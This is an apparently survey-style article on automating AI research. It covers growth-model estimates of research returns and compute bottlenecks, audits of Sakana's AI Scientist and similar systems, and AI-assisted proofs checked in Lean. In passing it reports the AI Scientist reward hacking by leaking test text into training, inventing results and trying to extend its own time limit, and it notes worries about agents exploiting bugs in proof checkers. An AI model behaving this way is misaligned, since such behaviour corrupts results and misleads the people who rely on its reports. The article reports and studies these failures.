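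The model also leaves out hardware. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two feedback loops, in which AI improves chip technology and AI increases chip production. Better AI can also earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect these wider economic loops to be slower, which is why most of the debate is about software alone.

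### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues first estimate r for the American economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which makes r about 0.27. A more careful statistical fit gives about 0.25. If r were this low for AI research, automating it would not set off an explosion.

The evidence for this figure is weak, though. Effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of data are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent years would be. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

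Their second case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day, and converted gains in Elo rating into savings in compute, counting 100 points as roughly a doubling of efficiency. They estimated r at 0.83 from 255 data points spanning 2013 to 2024. The standard error was 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible. They estimated λ at only 0.39, which is low enough that progress would slow very gradually, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the last. But a Stockfish test consists mostly of computation, so the result may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to researchers.

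The estimates for AI itself are higher. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the rate of software improvement with the growth of research effort and concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden took their central estimate from computer vision, which trains programs to interpret images. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and for language models.

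The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The equation implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

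Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips provide the same total amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks.

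The efficiency of AI on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold, which puts r for efficiency at 1.07. Tadepalli puts r for capability at 3.45, inferring it from the growing length of the software tasks that models can complete, since nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times and got an explosion in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

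| Source | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | American productivity | 0.25 | Very uncertain |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
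| Tadepalli | AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so they don't establish whether each doubling in such a loop would come faster than the last. In the short run, raising r slightly above 1 has a modest effect. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take five years at r = 1 and a little over four years at r = 1.07. Raising r from 1 to 2 matters much more.

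Every estimate of r depends on what is counted as research effort. In a young field, the number of people at the leading projects grows much faster than the number in the whole field, so counting only the leaders gives a lower r. Counting only people also leaves out the chips that AI companies were buying for experiments. If those chips contributed to past progress, an r that attributes all of it to people is too high for a world in which the AI workforce grows and the stock of chips does not.

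### When the chips run short

The interviews with AI company researchers described earlier ended with the prediction that compute for experiments would hold back even a huge AI workforce. Economists can express this objection with a standard formula for combining two inputs:

output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, human or artificial, K is the compute available for experiments, and ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, labour and compute are interchangeable. The lower ρ is, the more each depends on the other. With L and K both at 1, output is 1. The next table keeps K at 1 and increases only L.

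| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so only the compute term is left and output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Any such ceiling rules out an explosion on fixed hardware if ideas also get harder to find, because research effort stops growing while the problems keep getting harder. But the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1 and 16 at ρ = −0.25, and research sixteen times as productive would still be an enormous change. At ρ = −0.25, the 900-fold increase in mental labour from the interviews would raise output about eightfold.

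In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate ρ from AI companies' spending, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to such a change by greatly increasing their compute per employee, compute can probably replace labour fairly easily, but if the ratio barely moves, they probably need both. The paper reports the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), so values above 1 mean that there is no ceiling.

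Two estimates of this elasticity gave opposite answers. The first measured compute directly and gave 2.58, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The second counted how many experiments close to the size of the newest models a company could afford, and gave −0.10. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

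Neither result is strong. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the result "badly wrong". The ratio is also in doubt, because Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs (cited by Cunningham and colleagues).

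The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowers the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They call their robustness checks "qualitatively similar", which overstates the similarity in this case. But the practical difference is smaller than it looks, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of around 300-fold.

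Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality, so the number of possible experiments grows along with the AI workforce. More efficient software could also shorten training runs, which otherwise delay each new generation of models by months.

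Whitfill and Wu's second version rules out that gain because it assumes that researchers must test ideas at close to the full size of the newest model. More efficient software doesn't change how many full-size runs fit on a fixed stock of chips. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn from experiments on small models what will work on large ones. If they can, and if AI systems learn to extrapolate from those experiments better than people can, the stock of chips limits progress less.

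An intermediate model makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes this formula from Ryan Greenblatt and uses it to argue that extra chips account for a good part of the company's recent speed-up. With compute fixed, ten times the labour would give about 3.5 times the progress, and adding labour would keep increasing progress without limit. But if only labour can grow, a runaway loop needs r above roughly 1.8, because labour's exponent is only 0.55. Among the central estimates of r listed above, only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is that high.

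### Better methods or bigger training runs

All these models use past software progress to predict what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Some unusually direct evidence about that progress comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally estimated. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, pointed out that the strongest models could still be exceptions.

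Earlier estimates put the gain in software efficiency at about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about six each year. Faster software progress implies a higher r, unless research effort also grew faster.

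Some of this progress may depend on growing compute, however, because certain methods help large models much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If most past gains were of this kind, similar gains would run out once training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping beyond a point set by the available training compute.

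Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so their growth barely inflates the measured gains. This is a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it. Kaplan's figures support Davidson to some extent, since Claude improved a great deal without enormous training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the opposing argument about experiments. Kaplan's two points are compatible, because finding a good training method can take far more compute than using it once.

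It also matters what kind of research produced the gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their training runs were tiny, at most 10¹⁹ operations, and companies' private data and methods may not have followed the same pattern. If the result holds more widely, an automated researcher would have to be good at finding and making data as well as at inventing algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text is a one-time gain, but that AI might more easily produce large numbers of the tasks and exercises used in later training.

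### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues' paper sets out a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute, and roughly checks whether AI meets it. The paper contains no dated forecast, although *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites it, together with the scenario AI 2027, as an example of forecasts of explosive progress.

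The check uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of Ho, Denain and colleagues' common scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation has four steps:

1. Past models suggest that one more point takes about 15% more training compute, or software that is about 15% more efficient.
2. Software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1, and 15% better software takes about 15% more research effort.
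3. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%.
4. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which Claude gained 16 points. This works out at 9% a point.

Because 9% a point is less than the required 15%, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. Reaching 15% a point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive. They also think the reported fourfold gain is very probably too high, and that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs compute.

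The second step is the least certain. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, r rises to about 1.6 and the threshold drops to a little over 9%, almost exactly the reported figure. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and AI would already have passed it. But research effort may recently have grown faster than threefold a year because companies now run so many agents, which would raise the threshold. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore much less certain than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

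### Low apples

The standard equation treats AI labour as more of the same labour that people provide. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty dropped that assumption in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026). Their model represents possible improvements as apples at different heights on a tree. AI agents pick very quickly but only up to a certain height, while people pick more slowly but can reach higher.

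Suppose an AI agent can find improvements only up to a certain level of difficulty. When a company first uses the agent on a research problem that only people have worked on, it finds many improvements quickly. Once it has found all the improvements it can, running a thousand more copies would find nothing, and the company does better to spend its money on human researchers until a more capable model arrives. Progress therefore comes in bursts, roughly one for each generation of models, although frequent releases would make the total look smooth. An agent's measured ability also depends on who has already worked on the problem. It may match a month of human work on code that only people have optimised, but achieve almost nothing on code that another agent has just optimised.

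The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, illustrates the difference between major and routine improvements. By early 2026, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. People introduced Muon, the optimiser from the Berlin study, in this contest, and it cut the training time at that point by 21%. Two records that AI systems helped to set saved about 1% each, through standard tricks such as replacing slow code with faster library functions. Agents have improved since then, and Kirgis and colleagues list a May 2026 project in which agents beat a human baseline on the same contest.

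This improvement fits the model, in which each generation of agents can solve harder problems than the last. The model leaves open whether solving the problems within one generation's reach is enough to build the next. If it is, the agents never need to wait for people, and the bursts of progress could join into a self-sustaining loop. If building a more capable agent requires solving one of the hardest problems, people remain essential however many agents a company runs.

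Cunningham and colleagues' later paper shows how such a burst can stall even when agents are still making progress. If AI can improve only some of the steps in training a model, the other steps eventually take up most of the resources, as in the partly automated working week. They expect designing new kinds of model to be one of the slow steps, because checking a new design takes a lot of resources. Research might then speed up for a while and slow down again.

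## Systems that carry a study from idea to written paper

In all the growth models, software replaces the researchers at some point. Since 2024, several groups have tried this on a small scale, with systems that choose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. Computer scientists have been automating parts of the research process since the 1970s.

### Early discovery programs

Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, searched for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. It stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering old ones. For example, a program that compared the lengths of two lists represented numerical equality. Lenat wrote hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that steered AM towards promising concepts and rated the results. AM then explored on its own. Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it stalled because it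 could not discover powerful new heuristics for the areas it reached.

Lenat then built EURISKO, which could also alter its own heuristics. Lenat (1983) describes results in eight fields, including the design of naval fleets and three-dimensional chips. Because Lisp has mathematical roots, a small change to a mathematical definition written in it often produces another sensible definition. But a small change to a heuristic written in Lisp usually produces nonsense, so Lenat had to develop a new language for heuristics. Haase (1987) concludes in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a language in which the form of a statement stays close to its meaning. Lenat also had to enter the knowledge for each field by hand. Frustrated by this work, he started Cyc, a long project to write down general knowledge for computers. A language model learns much of that knowledge from text, which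 is probably why complete research systems became practical only recently.

Pat Langley's program BACON searched tables of numbers for laws. Given each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the length of its year, P, it multiplied and divided the columns until it found that D³/P² was the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. People had collected the data and chosen the columns.

Ross King's group presented the robot scientist Adam in 2009. Adam formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for particular enzymes, chose experiments to test them, collected data by growing the yeast with laboratory robots, and interpreted the results. The group then confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. Adam could complete this cycle only for the one type of question its builders had programmed it to study.

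### Inside the AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist in 2024 and a second version, often called v2, in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both. The system works only on machine learning, so it needs no laboratory, unlike Adam and today's AI systems for biology and chemistry. It is a scaffold that sends each step to ordinary commercial language models.

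| Step | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Working code for one small experiment, plus one or two sample ideas | A broad topic |
| Ideas | Variations on the supplied experiment | Proposals that resemble a paper's abstract |
| Novelty check | Up to ten rounds of literature search | Literature search while forming the idea |
| Experiments | Up to five in a row, two hours each at most | A branching search in four stages, one hour per attempt at most |
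| Writing | Section by section | The whole paper at once, then revisions |
| Review | Automated | Automated |

For each idea, the first version's model writes a title, a plan and ratings from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The prompt includes an instruction to be "cautious and realistic". *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer edition of the *Nature* paper, reproduces ideas from one run. The model rated every idea from the fourth to the twenty-second 9 out of 10 for interest, so these ratings don't help in choosing between them.

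To check whether an idea is new, the model sends queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results for each query. It rejects the idea if it finds a paper that overlaps heavily with it. If it searches for the wrong words and misses the relevant papers, it can accept an old idea as new.

The first version ran its experiments in a fixed order, each building on the last, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results were often short-sighted. The second version uses a tree search instead. Each node in the tree is one complete attempt, with a plan, code, results and graphs. The system marks a node as faulty if its code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a graph unclear. It develops several nodes at the same time. With a set probability, it tries to repair a faulty node. Otherwise,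 it tries to improve the working node that a model rates most promising.

The search has four stages. The system gets a simple prototype working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a model picks the best node, and the next stage begins from there. The system also repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary. Producing a paper takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

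Sakana AI's claim that the second version no longer depends on code written by people may be too strong. The blogger lovkush read the released code and reports, in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, that the system is first prompted for ideas that can start "from the provided codebase". But the example files contained only generic code for loading data and training a network, so the system had much more freedom than before. lovkush was unsure of this reading. According to a note on Sakana AI's code page, which lovkush also quotes, the second version does not necessarily write better papers than the first and fails more often.

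### Cheap papers and a lenient reviewer

Yamada and colleagues put the cost of the first version at about $10–15 a paper. They ran it with four language models on three research topics. The next table shows the total results for each model.

| Model | Papers completed from 154 ideas | Best automated score | Cost per completed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 5 | About $9 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 3 | About $21 |
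| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | 4 | About $0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | 2 | About $5 |

The scores use a ten-point scale from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, on which 5 means "borderline accept". No model averaged more than 3.4 on any topic.

These scores came from an automated reviewer, a language model that writes five separate reviews and then, in the role of a conference chair, combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, and concluded that it performs about as well as people. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, which matches the agreement between two human committees.

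The averages are equal, but the kinds of mistake differ greatly. The automated reviewer passed 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while in the human comparison, the second committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. The automated reviewer's decisions also depend heavily on the prompt. In one of Yamada and colleagues' tests, a positive instruction raised the share of rejected papers that the reviewer passed from 45% to 88%, and a negative instruction lowered it to 18%. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good, though the scores may still be useful for comparing papers under the same prompt. Lu and colleagues use them this way to show that papers improved with newer language models.

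### Three manuscripts at a workshop

A stronger test is to send the papers to human reviewers who don't know which ones a machine wrote. Sakana AI and its academic partners did this in 2025 with the second version, at an ICLR workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. The conference and the workshop organisers agreed to the test in advance, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI.

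Sakana AI's team submitted three manuscripts. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as everyone had agreed beforehand, because the field had not settled whether to publish research by AI. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers never carried out the final review, which could have overturned the scores. They later told the team that they would very probably have accepted the paper.

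The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, three typical submissions would include at least one acceptance about 97% of the time. The system's one acceptance in three is therefore not evidence that it matched the average entrant, though three papers are too few to show that it was worse. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

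People also made more of the choices than Sakana AI's first announcement suggested. The company wrote that its staff had only supplied the broad topic and picked three papers. According to Yamada and colleagues, the system produced 161 ideas, and people kept one for each paper. They then chose from 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 drafts, checking that the code ran, that it tested the stated idea and that the figures displayed properly. For the paper on crop pests, they also found the dataset and steered the prompt towards practical subjects.

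Lu and colleagues reply that this filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway. That is true of the text, which nobody edited. But a researcher who writes 37 drafts must also choose which three to submit, and the automated reviewer was too lenient to do this reliably. It rejected all three papers in its usual form, then passed the one that the human reviewers had liked after the team adjusted its prompt to workshop standards.

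The successful paper tested a way of helping neural networks combine simple operations they have learned. The method penalised large changes between the representations of neighbouring symbols during training. On artificial arithmetic problems, this did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. The team inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data, which makes the test much less informative about how well the network handles new problems.

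Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reproduce mentions this overlap. The paper also described its method unclearly, so readers might think the penalty applied to the network's internal memory instead of its inputs. One reviewer made this mistake, reported being confident in the assessment, and gave the paper a 7.

### An outside audit

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of the AI Scientist on a subject its developers had not chosen. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. An undergraduate spent about 15 hours preparing the code it needed. The system proposed ten ideas and also worked on two that the researchers had supplied.

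It labelled all twelve ideas as new. They included micro-batching, a well-known training technique, and e-fold cross-validation, a recent method that the group had supplied as a sample. Semantic Scholar had papers on e-fold cross-validation under that exact name.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of those that ran were wrong. In one, the system studied e-fold cross-validation, which tests a model with fewer repeated runs than the standard method to save energy. The system planned to try four settings but used only one, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. It then reported that the energy-saving method gave better results, which Beel and colleagues point out is impossible by design. In another paper, the system presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as an energy saving, even though memory use had gone up.

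The system wrote seven manuscripts, and four contained wrong or invented numbers. Its own reviewer rejected all seven but missed the most serious faults. Beel and colleagues also gave the reviewer ten papers written by people, five of which a conference had accepted. It recommended only one, which the conference had rejected. This reviewer ran on GPT-4o, which was also far too strict in Yamada and colleagues' tests. The later version, which ran on a different model, was too lenient.

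Each manuscript cost $6 in model fees and took about three and a half hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compare the quality to that of an unmotivated undergraduate's rushed assignment, but call the speed and price remarkable. The audit covers one subject, one dataset and one language model, GPT-4o, which had completed the fewest papers in Sakana AI's own tests. It is weak evidence of how the same scaffold would perform with a 2026 model.

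In their later paper, the developers, Yamada and colleagues, concede most of these faults. They write that the system can miss earlier work on an idea and invent results, and they advise against taking its papers at face value. One of the system's papers described an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. In language-modelling experiments, the system sometimes gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict, which produced excellent scores. This is reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what the task was meant to measure. When experiments ran out of time, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster.

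They mainly answer that better language models will fix many of these problems. They also mention that one of the system's ideas resembled one a human team later published to acclaim, although the human team carried it out better. This is one case, picked afterwards from many ideas, but it suggests that producing an idea was easier for the system than testing it properly.

### Zochi, Agents4Science and the systems of 2026

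Other developers have aimed at more selective conferences or built their own venues. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings have a much higher standard than a workshop. But Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped to prepare the manuscript, took part in internal review and worked on the reply to the reviewers. The AI Scientist cannot reply to reviewers, which can require new analysis or a change of argument.

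Yamada and colleagues, whose system competes with Zochi, also say that people guided Zochi's research and made the figures in an earlier peer-review experiment. An ICLR track for very short papers accepted papers by Carl, another competing system, although people wrote the related-work sections and the reviewers had on average recommended rejection.

Agent Laboratory, also from 2025, passes a project between agents that review the literature, run experiments and write a report. It is designed to let people give feedback between the stages. Volunteer PhD researchers assessed the results outside the conference system, without blind review.

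Agents4Science 2025 was the first conference devoted to AI-generated research, with AI systems as both lead authors and reviewers. Results from such a venue can be used to compare AI systems with one another, but not with human researchers. The same limit applies to the AI Scientist track at another conference, ICAIS 2025, which accepted 26 of 82 submissions. *EvoScientist* (2026) reports that the track accepted all six papers its system wrote and gave one of them the best paper award. If each paper had only the track's average chance of acceptance, all six would be accepted about once in a thousand attempts, so EvoScientist was almost certainly better than most of its competitors. Reviewers praised its new methods and experiments but found it weaker at explaining why it got the results it did.

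*ScientistTwo* (September 2026) makes the boldest claim, that its system produces expert-level research. The system takes accepted conference papers as input and writes new papers that build on them. Two automated reviewers scored these papers higher than the average accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026, and higher than papers from Agents4Science. The papers are also fuller than those of its predecessor, ScientistOne, with nine figures and twelve tables in one comparison instead of four and two. But automated reviewers may simply give higher scores to longer papers with more tables, and a system that starts from an accepted paper doesn't have to find a promising subject by itself. Human experts would need to check the results before readers could put much trust in the claim.

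### How much an acceptance proves

Acceptance by human reviewers is better evidence than an automated score, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by giving some of its submissions (about a tenth in 2021) to two separate committees. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

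The two figures are compatible. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and they agree on 12 or 13 of those. Each then accepts another 12 or 13 that the other rejects, so they disagree on about 25 papers. The committees agree mostly because both reject the weaker papers. So a single acceptance probably means that a paper is not among the worst, but it is much weaker evidence that the paper is good. A single rejection is also weak evidence that a system can't do research.

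This randomness favours anyone who can write papers cheaply. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one success. At $15 a paper, that costs $300. The developer could announce the acceptance and leave out the rest, so an acceptance reported without the number of submissions shows only that the system succeeded once. Sakana AI's team fixed the number of submissions with the organisers and reported both failures. The total number of submissions was also reported for the EvoScientist result.

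Reviewers also rarely check whether the experiments are right. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments, not every line, and the conference has grown so fast that many review work outside their speciality. The 57% overlap in the workshop paper was in the code, where a reviewer with only a few hours would be unlikely to look. Human authors make such mistakes too, but they usually know the project well enough to vouch for it. With AI-written papers, somebody else has to check the work. Kirgis and colleagues' alternative is to give an agent the question from an unpublished study and have the study's authors grade the answer.

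## Discoveries in mathematics and natural science

Solving a famous open problem is stronger evidence that an AI system can do research than having a paper accepted at a conference, which depends on the opinions of a few reviewers. The system has no known answer to copy, and specialists have strong reasons to look for mistakes. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026, mostly in mathematics. To judge how far a result counts as autonomous research, readers need to know who chose the question, who steered the work, who checked the answer and what it cost.

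### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function adds up 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and mathematicians extend it to complex values of s for which the sum does not converge. Apart from some easily described cases, the function equals zero only where the real part of s lies between 0 and 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann called it very probable that the real part of s at these zeros is always ½. If so, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

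On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account. Alpöge chose the problem and guided much of the work. He combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found a similar situation in number theory. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The argument uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November and began with a method that OpenAI had just announced, so the proof also drew on a rival company's AI research.

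Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, describes the proof as unusual among recent AI results because it seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to reporting summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The year's most famous result is therefore one of the weaker examples of a machine working alone. The evidence about who contributed what comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, although an employee trying to advertise the model would have had little reason to describe his own part in such detail.

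An earlier result on the same subject involved less guidance from a specialist. In August 2026, an internal Claude model raised the share of the zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%, Anthropic reported. Jarred Sumner, who posed the problem and guided the investigation according to the paper signed by Claude, had asked it to solve the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude failed at that but found the weaker result along the way, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), by Anthropic's count. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called this significant progress on a related problem but judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution, though Alpöge had the proof three months later.

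### What a proof checker establishes

The proof Alpöge published consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, rather than an ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The journalist Kevin Hartnett explains that people can therefore split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence that every piece is correct.

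The number theorist Kevin Buzzard had by chance posted four questions to ask of any such proof eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.
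2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The volunteers finished all this in about a day. A 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the day Alpöge released his code. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If a manuscript that long had survived such a reading, specialists could still have needed years to confirm it.

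The fourth question became more pressing in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an agent might exploit a bug when it could not find a proof. He had not seen an agent do this without instructions to try, but the bugs were real. In response, he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

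Writing proofs in Lean used to be so slow that few mathematicians did it. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents has since translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in just under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. The agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, so this was not a discovery. But an AI system that can write Lean can check its work as it goes. It submits a step, reads the error message and tries again within seconds or minutes, and no human expert has to read the failed attempts.

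Checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting or why it is true. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

### Counterexamples, a broken signature and record curves

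Some answers are so easy to check that they hardly need Lean. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, states that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map reverses it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches space at each point. Finding one such map that sends two points to the same place refutes the conjecture, and a computer can check both properties quickly. An AI model found a counterexample on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that others had verified it before Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

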